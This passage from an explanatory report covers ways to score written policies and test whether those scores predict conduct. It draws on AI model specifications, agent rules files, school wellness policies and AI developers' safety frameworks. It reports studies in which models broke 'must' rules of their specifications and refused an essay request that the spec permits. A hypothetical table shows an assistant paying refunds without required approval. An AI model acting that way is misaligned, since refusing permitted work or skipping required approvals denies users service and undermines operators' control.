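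with a weight of 5 for an obligation worded with "must" and 1.5 for one worded with "should". Suppose a model breaks one "must" rule in one test out of four, and one "should" rule in all four. The score is 1 − (5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 1) / 6.5, or 0.58. With equal weights it would be 0.38.

Rhodes and Singer applied this to eleven documents containing 1,003 obligations. The panel of models accepted 68.0% of the obligations in two developers' specifications, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It accepted 25.4% of those in rules of conduct for financial firms and 16.0% of those in two analytical reports on AI. Many of the rejected obligations apply to a company and its staff, who cannot meet them in one chatbot reply. The panel would probably reject most of the rules in an organisation's AI-use policy, because employees have to follow them.

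An expert then judged 60 of the obligations without knowing which ones the panel had accepted. In the developers' specifications, the expert agreed that 17 of 18 accepted obligations bind an AI system, a precision of 94.4%. In the analytical reports the precision was 50.0%, but the expert judged only four accepted obligations there. The expert would also have kept 10 of the 18 obligations that the panel had rejected from the specifications. Rhodes and Singer explain that these documents often describe how the assistant behaves without stating it as a rule. The compliance score therefore leaves out a substantial part of what the specifications require.

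Extraction stated the obligation faithfully in 53 of 56 cases, but the expert noticed that it sometimes dropped a qualification. If it dropped "above $200" from the refund rule, a judge would mark the assistant down for correctly paying a $50 refund without approval. Rhodes and Singer conclude that dropped qualifications make models look less compliant than they are.

The scores also depend on which model judges the replies, as they do when a model scores the policy itself. Rhodes and Singer had two other models rescore a sample of the stored replies. The order of the tested systems hardly changed, and the only two that swapped places were 0.02 apart. But the score of one system, Gemma 2 9B, differed by up to 0.22 between judges. On one set of tests, GPT-4o broke the "must" rules of OpenAI's specification 35.0% of the time according to the main judge, and 22.5% and 42.5% according to the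 other two. A company can use such a test to compare systems, but should be wary of a fixed pass mark.

Comparing policies is harder than comparing systems, because some policies are harder to follow. Every system in the study scored higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's specification. Three systems from other developers, unconnected to either document, scored 8.1 to 12.3 points higher on the constitution. Rhodes and Singer attribute this to a difference in difficulty between the documents. A reader who took compliance as a measure of writing quality would wrongly conclude that the constitution was better drafted.

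A match between a model's behaviour and a document does not prove that the document caused the behaviour. The version of GPT-4o in the study was sixteen months older than the edition of the specification. On a shared set of tests, GPT-5.5, released after that edition, broke 31.7% of the "must" rules, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. But two Claude models, whose developer did not write the document, broke only 22.0% and 23.2% of the same rules. To measure the effect of the text, a company needs to test its assistant with and without the policy.

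Judging compliance over a whole task may be harder still. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares ways of evaluating agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. None of the automatic evaluators did better on policy compliance than a rule that called every case compliant. The rule's weighted agreement was 0.688, while the evaluators' ranged from 0.595 to 0.672. Including the policy document lowered the strongest judge model's agreement to 0.460. People also found the judgement difficult, with raw agreement between 0.65 and 0.74, and their labels converged only after the criterion was narrowed to outcomes.

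An unreliable measure of behaviour makes a valid policy score look less valid than it is, just as unreliable expert ratings do. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* recommends turning each clause of a policy into a check on recorded events, and separating out the clauses that need interpretation. For the refund rule, software can check whether an approval came before every refund above $200, but determining whether a customer reported a "safety problem" requires interpretation.

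### Disagreement as a measure of clarity

A company can test the clauses that need interpretation the same way it did with the support managers, by measuring how much readers disagree about the same cases. The readers can also be language models.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules and asked five openly available models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each. They measured disagreement by entropy, which can be written as

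disagreement = −sum of (p × log₂ p)

where p is the share of judges who give each answer. If all five agree, the result is 0. If they split four to one it is 0.72, and if they split three to two it is 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in more than 85%. One of the two required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Most conversations with a chatbot have little to do with humanity's benefit, so the models may have disagreed partly about whether a reply on an everyday subject can break such a rule. If so, clarifying when the rule applies would help more than defining its terms.

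He and colleagues also found that instructions for reading a rule can reduce disagreement. They took the five rules that divided the models most and added one of twelve interpretive strategies from legal practice, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such guidance. Some strategies helped with one rule but not another. Separately, they had a language model rewrite unclear rules to reduce disagreement among simulated interpreters, and they report that this made judgements more consistent.

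A bad rule can produce low disagreement. For example, readers would rarely disagree about how to apply a rule to grant every refund request immediately. Models trained on similar text may also share a reading that the policy's writers did not intend, which is a reason to include some people among the readers.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied how models act instead of how they judge. They generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The spread of these scores measured how much the twelve models disagreed.

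The researchers then had three other models judge, by majority vote, whether the answers of five OpenAI models met OpenAI's specification. All five answers failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. In a further sample, all five failed on 0.7% of requests with low disagreement and 9.7% of those with high disagreement.

They reasoned that if the specification allows any acceptable answer, five very different answers should include at least one. When all five fail, the specification itself is a likely cause. Reading some of these cases supported this. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid giving dangerous information. For some requests about risky research, refusing broke the first principle and helping broke the second.

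Disagreement among the models is more useful for showing a drafting team where to look than for judging the text. Even among the requests with strong disagreement, all five models failed on only about one in twenty, and these failures included answers whose compliance the judges found ambiguous. The rates also don't show how often ordinary users would run into a conflict, because the researchers designed the requests to create conflicts.

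Models can also agree when the specification's principles conflict. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the specification's requirement to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, which is in tension with its requirement to be accurate. The models had learned the same response from shared training, so their agreement hid the conflict.

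When asked about weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed every answer. Zhang and colleagues think the specification lacks detail here because it doesn't state which answer is better. But a company might reasonably leave that choice to the model, and then the disagreement wouldn't indicate a fault in the specification.

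Agreement among the three judging models had a kappa of only 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed an answer that supplied one because everything in it was accurate, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed the same answer for leaving out well-established science. According to Zhang and colleagues, most such disagreements came from different readings of the specification and few from oversight. The disagreements make the compliance figures less reliable, but the specification's authors can use them to find passages to clarify.

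People's answers can provide the same kind of evidence. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a governance manifest for open-source software projects. In this file, a project states how risky different kinds of AI-assisted changes are, what evidence each needs and who must approve it. Fifteen participants reviewed proposed changes with and without materials based on the manifest. They identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the materials and in 15 of 37 without them.

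The difference is large, and it comes from what reviewers could work out, which is stronger evidence than their opinion of the text. However, the manifest's materials include evidence prepared for each change, so the reviewers had more information as well as clearer rules. The result supports writing down risk levels and required evidence, but it doesn't show how much a project would gain by rewording its existing rules.

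### A fault in the text or in the system

When an assistant mishandles a request, the policy may be unclear or the assistant may have ignored a clear rule. A single compliance rate does not distinguish between these causes. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) offers a way to separate them. It takes the safety rules that a model states for itself and uses each rule to predict whether the model will refuse a given request. It excludes requests as unpredictable when the rule does not settle whether the model should refuse. The consistency score is the share of the remaining predictions that are correct.

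When a company tests its policy, the cases excluded because managers disagree about what the policy requires are as informative as the score. Suppose the support managers agree on what the refund rule requires in 16 of 20 cases, and the assistant does what they agreed in 12 of those 16. The rule is clear in 80% of the cases, and the assistant follows it in 75% of the clear ones. Reporting only that the assistant acted correctly in 12 of 20 cases would overstate the compliance problem and hide the gaps in the rule.

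Repeating each case helps to locate the fault. These results are invented:

| Request | Ten managers | Assistant, ten runs | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 refund, polite customer | All require approval | Seeks approval in all ten | None |
| $250 refund, angry customer in a hurry | All require approval | Pays without approval in four | The system |
| Stolen password | Six would hand over, four would not | Hands over in five | The text |
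| Threatening message from another customer | Five would hand over, five would not | Hands over in all ten | The text, hidden by the model's habit |

The last case is easy to miss because the assistant behaves consistently and perhaps sensibly. But the policy doesn't require that behaviour, so a newer model with different defaults could act differently under the same text. A low clarity score for "safety problem" would be correct even though the tests found no bad behaviour.

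The AGENTS.md experiment fits neither description well. Sonnet 5 followed the prohibitive wording far less often than the prescriptive one. A person would understand either sentence, so the fault seems to lie with the system. Yet a company that cannot retrain the model can still fix much of the problem by rewriting the sentence. Lowering the prohibitive version's clarity score would misdescribe the text and mislead a company whose model follows prohibitions well. A company would do better to leave the clarity score unchanged and report compliance separately, naming the model and agent software it tested.

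## Do ratings of written policies predict what organisations do?

Researchers compare many organisations, each with its own policy, because nobody can run the same school district or AI developer under two versions of a policy, as a company can with an AI assistant.

American school wellness policies, which set rules on food, exercise and health teaching, are well suited to comparing policy ratings with practice. A 2004 federal law required every school district in the federal meal programmes to have one by the 2006–07 school year. As a result, many districts wrote policies on the same topics at about the same time. Human raters have scored these policies, and school staff have reported what their schools do.

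### Firm wording in Connecticut

Schwartz, Henderson and colleagues (2012), in *Strength and Comprehensiveness of District School Wellness Policies Predict Policy Implementation*, obtained the policies of 151 Connecticut school districts. Trained researchers scored each policy on 96 items, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for vague or weak language and 2 for a firm, specific rule. For example, a statement that vending machines "should include items which are healthful" earned a 1. A rule limiting every item sold to one serving, with no trans fat and at most 35% of its calories from sugar, earned a 2.

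The items produced two scores out of 100. Comprehensiveness reflects how much of the list a policy mentions, which is close to how coverage is defined for written AI policies. Strength reflects how much of the list it covers in firm, specific language.

School principals reported which of the matching practices were fully in place in spring 2006 and again a year later, when the policies should have taken effect. Among the 261 who answered both times, the average share rose from 27% to 40%. Schwartz and colleagues then tested whether strength predicted the second figure:

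| Predictors | Coefficient for policy strength | Variation explained by all predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy strength alone | 0.215 | 2.6% |
| Plus practices already in place in 2006 | 0.180 | 10.7% |
| Plus barriers, school level and district characteristics | 0.182 | 24.6% |

The coefficient was statistically significant each time, but the effect was small. In the last row, organisations whose policies scored 10 points higher for strength had 1.8 percentage points more of the practices fully in place. On its own, strength had a correlation of about 0.16 with practice. Comprehensiveness was a slightly weaker predictor of a looser outcome (practices at least under development), explaining 1.8% of the variation on its own.

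In Schwartz and colleagues' full model, later practice was more strongly associated with earlier practice than with policy strength, although they call a strong policy the best predictor. A difference of one standard deviation in 2006 practice went with a difference of 3.5 percentage points in later practice, compared with 2.4 points for policy strength.

The design has two advantages over most studies of this kind. Different people scored the text and reported the practices, so one rater's general impression could not raise both figures. The analysis also used the 2006 survey to account for schools that were already doing well. However, some principals may have reported what the policy required instead of what happened.

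### Weaker links in later studies

Researchers later used shorter versions of the same tool, known as WellSAT, with less consistent results. In *The Relationship between Written District Policies and School Practices among High-Need Districts*, Boehm, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) matched 22 pairs of policy items and practices across 295 schools in 70 New York districts. When they pooled all the pairs, the odds that a school followed a practice were 1.89 times as high under a strong policy as under a weak one. When they analysed the pairs separately, they found only one significant difference, which was between a weak policy and no policy on the marketing of unhealthy snacks in fundraisers.

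Small samples may explain why some results show no significant link between written policy and practice. In one comparison, 59% of elementary schools with a strong policy restricted food at class celebrations, compared with 43% of those with a weak policy and 19% of those with none, but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Pooling items can also create a link between policy strength and practice that no single item has, if the more common practices also tend to have stronger policies. In this sample, 86% of schools had a written physical-education curriculum, and 27 districts had strong policies on it while 17 had weak ones. By contrast, 12% of schools had a comprehensive physical-activity plan, and two districts had strong policies on it while 18 had weak ones.

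If the policies made no difference to either practice and every district had the same number of schools, pooling the two items would still show the practice in place in 81% of cases with a strong policy and 48% of cases with a weak one. Boehm and colleagues adjusted for enrolment, poverty and ethnicity, but they do not mention adjusting for how common each practice was. Part of the 1.89 may therefore reflect which topics districts tend to write firm rules about.

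Chriqui, Leider and colleagues (2021), in *State Wellness Policy Requirement Laws Matter for District Wellness Policy Comprehensiveness*, used a different coding tool and a national sample of 514 school food authorities, the bodies that run school meals. Authorities with policies in the most comprehensive third reported fully implementing 1.8 more of 11 components than the least comprehensive third. The middle third did no better than the least comprehensive third, and the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and implementation, calculated without survey weights, was only 0.05.

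Even this weak link may be overstated. To report a component as fully implemented, a director had to choose the answer "addressed in policy and fully implemented". A district that followed a practice without writing it down could not get credit for it, so the outcome partly depended on the policy's contents. Jacobs and Wallach warn against this kind of overlap.

Mosack (2010, *Examination of the Facilitators, Barriers, and Relationships Among School Nutrition Policies*) found little agreement between the written nutrition policies of 48 low-income Michigan school districts and what administrators and food-service directors reported. A policy's quality depended mainly on which template the district used. A high score may therefore reflect the template's author more than the district. The same could happen with AI-use policies if many companies insert the sections that one vendor's software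 suggests.

Watson (2026), in *Wellness Policies in Action*, found no significant correlation between policy and practice scores in a single district. The policy was mostly worded as suggestions, and the schools' practice scored higher than the text in nine of ten areas. This is an example of a weak text alongside better practice, but one district provides little evidence about differences between districts.

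Practice can also fall short of written policy. *Evaluating School Wellness Policies Using the WellSAT* (McCauley, Prentiss and colleagues, 2026) summarises self-assessments from more than 150 Connecticut districts. More than a third of the districts reported that teachers used food as a reward in breach of the district's own policy. Between 2022 and 2025, the average policy score on this item barely changed, from 1.30 to 1.35 out of 2, while the practice score fell from 1.36 to 1.13.

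On another item, nutrition standards for all food sold during the school day, the policy score fell from 1.76 to 1.28 while the practice score rose from 1.56 to 1.95. McCauley and colleagues suggest that districts may have removed the relevant language, or that the assessment's wording had become more detailed. If the second explanation is right, the policy score fell because of a change in the instrument rather than in the policies. A clarity score can drop in the same way when someone rewrites the scoring prompt.

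### Capable organisations write better policies

A policy's score can predict practice even if the text has no effect on practice. A district with enough staff, money and interest in health may write a careful policy and also run good programmes. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor influences both the score and the outcome.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that an organisation's capacity accounts for 40% of the variation in its policy scores and 30% of the variation in its practice, and that the two have nothing else in common. Then

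correlation between policy score and practice = √(0.40 × 0.30) = 0.35

This is about twice the correlation in the Connecticut study, although in the model nobody's behaviour depends on the text.

Capacity seems to matter in schools. Budd, Schwarz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 112 high-school administrators for *Factors Influencing the Implementation of School Wellness Policies in the United States*. The most common obstacles were a lack of time or coordination (37%) and a lack of money (33%), and Budd and colleagues conclude that developing organisational capacity may be critical. In Connecticut, principals who reported poor coordination or scarce resources had fewer practices in place.

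Differences in the populations that policies serve can also confound the comparison. *The Quality of School Wellness Policies and Energy-Balance Behaviors of Adolescent Mothers* reports that white mothers were more common in districts with the highest-rated policies, and black mothers in districts with the lowest-rated. Any difference in the mothers' health could therefore come from the many other differences in their circumstances. The direction of this bias is hard to guess, because Connecticut districts with more low-income pupils had slightly stronger policies.

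Confounding probably doesn't explain all of the Connecticut result, because the coefficient for strength fell only from 0.215 to 0.182 after Schwartz and colleagues adjusted for earlier practice, reported barriers and district characteristics. But those adjustments could have missed, for example, a new superintendent who cared about nutrition, insisted on a strong policy in 2006 and pushed schools to change the following year. Boehm and colleagues also suggest that districts may have written some policies to match what their schools already did.

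Whether confounding is a problem depends on how the score is used. A regulator can use the score to decide which organisations to inspect first if it predicts conduct, even if the text doesn't affect that conduct. A drafting team needs to know whether a better text would change conduct. If the score predicts conduct only because an organisation's capacity affects both, the prediction gives the team no reason to rewrite the policy.

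The regulator's prediction may not last either. If every organisation has a language model draft its policy, the text will reveal less about the organisation. In the simple model, the correlation between policy scores and practice falls from 0.35 to 0.12 if capacity explains 5% of the variation in scores instead of 40%.

Oversight may affect implementation more than a policy's text does. Some states require school districts to submit their wellness policies for review. Chriqui and colleagues found that food authorities in those states reported fully implementing about 60% of the components, compared with 45% elsewhere. Policies in those states were also more comprehensive, but this did not significantly account for the difference in implementation. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not have caused the difference.

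Boehm and colleagues suggest that a written policy matters most where people disagree about a practice or don't know how to carry it out. Most elementary schools in their sample kept unhealthy snacks out of vending machines whether or not the district had a rule. If the same is true of AI policies, the clarity of a refund rule would have little effect on staff who already seek approval for large refunds, and more on staff who think approval is a waste of time.

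### From human ratings to a language model's scores

People, not language models, produced the policy scores in these studies. The Connecticut study shows that a score based only on a policy's text can weakly predict practice. A language model's score would predict practice only to the extent that it reflected the same features, or others that also predict practice.

Suppose a model's strength scores correlated at 0.70 with the researchers' scores, and were related to practice only through what the two sets of scores had in common. Their correlation with practice would then be 0.70 × 0.16, or 0.11. It might be even lower, because the model may misjudge firmness of wording, which is central to the strength score. Boehm and colleagues advise districts to write "will" and "shall" instead of "may" and "should", but the language-model judges that Chen and colleagues tested usually missed changes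 of this kind.

### Twelve safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve AI developers' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (no mention) to 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

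Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined any company's best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues describe the standard as aspirational, so 34% is not a failing grade. *Wellness School Assessment Tool Version 3.0* similarly warns users not to turn its scores into letter grades, because the coding reflects the strongest versions of policies.

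The ratings depend on judgement. One researcher initially scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This process can catch mistakes, but it does not show how closely independent raters would have agreed. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The team published its quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

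Stelling and colleagues conclude that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. For example, many frameworks set limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and give no measurable conditions. If a company writes that it "may" pause development when a risk becomes severe, it can either pause or continue without contradicting the text.

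Vague commitments also distort comparisons between text and conduct. Suppose company A promises to publish safety results before every release and does so for three releases out of four, while company B promises to publish them "where appropriate" and never does. If each company is judged against its own policy, A has broken its promise for a quarter of its releases, but nobody can show that B has broken its promise at all. A fair comparison would judge both companies against the same list of actions, just as a comparison of refund policies should use the same test cases for every version.

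Stelling and colleagues give an example of a commitment specific enough to check. In its framework, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The framework's score could not reflect this because the team scored only the frameworks' text. Such scores would be too low for a company with good unpublished practices and too high for one that made detailed promises and ignored them.

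*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines whether leading developers kept their pledges to the American government. Researchers need to compare promises with conduct in this way before anyone can use a framework's score to predict what a company will do. Stelling and colleagues say that better frameworks could substantially improve safety if, as they assume, framework quality is associated with lower risk.

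Twelve companies are too few to test that assumption well. With twelve pairs of scores and outcomes, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Detecting a correlation of 0.16, as in the Connecticut schools, would usually take about 300 organisations. Researchers could learn more by following particular commitments over time, provided each one specifies who must do what and when.

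The school results also suggest looking at who checks the commitments. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for internal audit. California's SB-53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Fines could make companies follow their frameworks more often, but they also give companies a reason to write weaker ones.

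### Commitments that change after scoring

A company can also make its policy match its conduct by changing the policy. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. A draft is not a binding commitment, but someone who read only the final framework would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded thresholds xAI once proposed.

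Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The company released version 3 in February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment had closed. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anyone who used the old score in March 2026 to judge whether Anthropic would pause was relying on a rating of a policy the company had already replaced.

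A company may revise its policy as a reasonable response to new evidence or to drop an inconvenient promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without clear justification, and point out that outsiders can't easily tell which kind of revision they are seeing unless companies publish their changes and reasons. A study of whether scores predict conduct should therefore keep a dated copy of each policy it scores, judge later conduct against that copy, and record any weakening of a commitment as an outcome.

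## How can a scorer be tested before its scores are used?

Suppose the company with the customer-service chatbot has its refund rule and nineteen alternative drafts, all meant to do the same job. It wants a scorer to rate the twenty drafts for clarity and completeness, and hopes to use the highest-scoring one. It can test the scorer in stages, starting with the cheap tests so that an obviously faulty scorer fails before the company pays for experts' time.

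The company should decide in advance which result would stop the plan at each stage, because a disappointing result is easy to excuse afterwards. Chen and colleagues, for example, set a minimum of 75% agreement among their annotators before collecting any data. Policy scores have no established limits, so the company has to choose ones that suit its decision.

### State the use

The company first writes down what it will decide with the scores, who will decide, and what harm a mistake could do. Here the head of support will choose one of twenty drafts. A wrongly paid refund costs a few hundred dollars, but a mishandled report of a burning battery could injure someone, so high scores on other parts of a draft should not make up for a missing rule on safety reports.

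The plan stops here if no score would change the decision. It also stops if the managers cannot agree on what the assistant should do in important cases, because they need to settle the refund policy before anyone can score drafts of it.

The twenty drafts should include some short, thorough ones and some long, vague ones. If the most thorough drafts are also the longest, it will be hard to tell in later tests whether the scores reflect thoroughness or length.

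### Split the dimensions into items

Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* is a first-hand account of replacing a model's overall judgement with narrower questions. The tool finds research for policymakers and scores the strength of the evidence, not the quality of policies. At first, a language model used a rubric to give each document up to five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and users could not tell how the tool reached them.

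In the new version, a model reads a document's title and abstract, assigns it to a category such as systematic review or expert opinion, and explains its choice. Software then gives the document the base score for that category and applies explicit rules, such as a penalty for small samples in causal studies. The team checked the classification on 90 documents that people had labelled.

Policy Atlas doesn't compare the accuracy of the two methods, and its rules can be wrong. The team acknowledges that a small study of people's experience of social care may not deserve a penalty for its size. But a user who disagrees can now see which category or rule to dispute.

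The company can do something similar with items. Van der Kuil and colleagues had their models write a short rationale, quote the evidence and then answer yes or no. For the item "Does the policy state the amount above which a refund needs approval?", the quotation would be "any refund above $200". Software can confirm that those words occur in the draft, and a person can see in seconds whether they support the answer. To check a holistic score of 4 out of 5 for clarity, the person would have to read the whole draft and judge its clarity themselves.

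A model can quote a document accurately and still give the wrong answer. The language models in that study often answered yes to an item about all of an article's statistical models when the article reported the information for only some of them. A policy scorer could make the same mistake by quoting a rule about overheating batteries as proof that the policy covers every kind of safety report. Splitting such items helped raise agreement with the experts. After the revisions, kappa on the trauma studies rose from 0.52 to 0.73 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.31–0.40 to 0.42–0.52 for the other four models. Removing some difficult items may account for part of the rise.

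A "no" is harder to check than a "yes" because there is no passage to quote. Someone has to search the full draft for the missing content, at least for a sample of the "no" answers.

Items also miss conflicts between rules. Suppose a draft requires a supervisor's approval for large refunds and requires the assistant to resolve every complaint within five minutes. Each rule passes its own items with an exact quotation, but the assistant cannot follow both when the supervisor takes ten minutes to reply. The company could add an item for each pair of rules, but a draft with 15 rules has 105 pairs, and some conflicts involve three rules or appear only in unusual cases. A person who reads the whole draft may notice these conflicts, which is one reason for the plan to keep a holistic rating by experts.

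The company should stop if two people answering the items independently still often disagree after a rewrite, or if a serious known defect changes none of the answers. It should test rewritten items on people as well as models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with one another but not more with humans.

### Fix the scorer

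The company then records the model version, prompt, items, scale and settings, and does not change them. A product name alone does not identify the model, because a vendor can switch the name to a newer version. Sunkavalli checked for such changes by having every model score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. The company can do the same with a dozen old policies. If their scores shift by more than they normally vary between repeated runs, it should start again with a version it can hold fixed.

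General rankings of models are a poor guide to choosing a scorer. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of tasks with objectively correct answers. A model that does well on either benchmark may still score refund policies badly.

### Run repeats and paired edits

The company scores every draft several times, using at least three models and several wordings of the prompt. It then uses generalizability theory to calculate the smallest gap between two drafts' scores that chance is unlikely to explain. If hardly any drafts differ by that much, the scorer cannot rank them, and the plan stops.

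Consistent scores can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found two judges whose judgments were highly repeatable but strongly favoured answers in one position. The company therefore makes paired edits to several drafts, including the padding tests, and compares each change in score with the change it predicted in writing. It should not use the scores if the clarity score usually stays the same or rises when "above $200" becomes "large refunds", or if adding a mission statement raises the completeness score as much as adding a useful exception does.

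### Collect blind ratings from the full text

Experts then rate all twenty drafts and answer the same items. They should read the full text of each draft, not a model's summary, and should not see the scores, the scorer's quotations or the authors' names until they have finished.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) shows how much preparation testing a scorer can take. It describes a form for rating AI-written summaries of patients' records. A panel of nine people defined the qualities to be rated over three rounds, three senior doctors tried out the form, and seven doctors trained on worked examples before rating summaries independently. The average of several doctors' ratings had a reliability of 0.867, but one doctor's ratings would be less reliable.

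The researchers calculated beforehand that, with five raters, each would need to do at least 84 evaluations for a reasonably precise estimate of agreement. The junior doctors typically took 11 minutes per evaluation, so 84 would take each person about 15 hours. With twenty drafts, each of the company's experts would do only 20 evaluations, so the company should add some of its other policies when it measures how well the experts agree.

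The researchers also told models to put errors into some summaries, and the doctors' ratings separated the worst summaries from the best. The company could run a similar check with a few deliberately broken refund drafts, but it should leave them out of the twenty because they would inflate every correlation.

If the experts disagree too much with one another, the company has to revise its definitions. If they agree but the scorer's results match their judgments no more closely than word count does, the company should drop the scorer.

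*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) shows why a simple comparison of this kind is worthwhile. The study compared 33 language-model judge set-ups with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. When workers had rated two answers differently, the best of the judges with nearly complete results put them in the workers' order 65.8% of the time, counting ties as half. A statistical model that used only the words in each answer did so 64.3% of the time, although it had been trained on more than 36,000 ratings.

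Their results also show that a scorer suitable for ranking answers may not be suitable for approving them. Workers rated 61.1% of the answers as acceptable without edits (at least 7 on a nine-point scale). The 33 judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%, although all of them ranked answers better than chance. One version of GPT-OSS-120B gave scores that averaged only 0.12 points above the workers', yet it accepted about 78% of the answers because its scores were bunched near the threshold. A company that approves drafts by score needs to check whether the scorer passes and fails the same drafts as experts do, as well as whether it ranks them similarly.

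### Correct for known error rates

Once experts have answered the items, the company can estimate how often the scorer is wrong in each direction. Sensitivity is the share of content present in a policy that the scorer marks as present. In the earlier 100-item table, it was 75 out of 80, or 0.9375. Specificity is the share of missing content that the scorer marks as missing, which was 5 out of 20, or 0.25, in the same table.

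Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The scorer would mark 75% of the items as present in a policy that contained none of them and 93.75% in a policy that contained them all, a range of less than 19 points. Correcting for this means dividing by 0.1875, which magnifies any error in the observed share more than fivefold. If the scorer marks 90% of the items as present, the corrected share is (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.1875, or 80%. If it marks 92%, the corrected share is about 91%.

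The error rates are also uncertain because they are estimated from only 80 present and 20 missing items. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected 80% a margin of about 30 percentage points either way, even if the observed 90% is exact. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed share of 30%, it took about 200 human-labelled cases to bring the interval below 10 points.

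The scorer may also make more mistakes on some drafts than on others, which can distort comparisons between them. Suppose a plain draft and a polished one each contain 80 of the 100 required items. The scorer correctly credits 75 of those 80 in each draft, but it also credits 15 of the 20 missing items in the plain draft and 17 in the polished one. It therefore reports 90% and 92%. Correcting both scores with the plain draft's error rates gives 80% and 91%, so the polished draft appears 11 points better even though the two are equally complete.

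Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example from a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval too wide to be useful. The company should therefore not use one correction to rank its drafts unless the experts' answers show that the error rates are similar across drafts. If sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, the scorer's answers carry almost no information about the content, and no correction can fix that.

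Prediction-powered inference also combines a few expert labels with many automated ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as using predictions on a large unlabelled sample to make estimates from a small labelled one more precise. Suppose the company wants to know what share of its 1,000 policies name an approver. The scorer finds one in 90% of them. Experts check a random 100 and find an approver in 79, while the scorer found one in 88 of the same 100. The basic estimate is 90% + (79% − 88%), or 81%.

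This corrects the average but not the score of any one policy, and the gain in precision may be small. Lyu and Thompson found small improvements at most. *The RAT* (2026) used a different statistical method to add 5,000 automated ratings to 200 human ones in a test of question answering. The interval narrowed only from 0.094 to 0.080, and the automated judge had too often accepted bad answers. The experts can read every draft if there are only twenty short ones.

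### Test behaviour on 50 scenarios per draft

The assistant then handles the same 50 scenarios under each draft, for 1,000 runs in all. Managers decide the correct action for each scenario beforehand and do not show the scenarios to the people who write the drafts. Some scenarios should be routine, and others should cover two $150 refunds on one order, a stolen password, a shift without a supervisor or a request late in a long conversation. The company should also run the scenarios without any policy to see what the assistant does by default. If the assistant does no better under most drafts than it does without a policy, or does equally well under most drafts, a score has no difference in behaviour to predict, and the plan stops.

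Suppose the clarity scores correlate at 0.5 with the share of correct actions. With 20 drafts, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.77, so the scores might predict behaviour well or hardly at all. With 100 drafts, the interval would run from 0.34 to 0.63. Using more scenarios per draft would barely narrow it.

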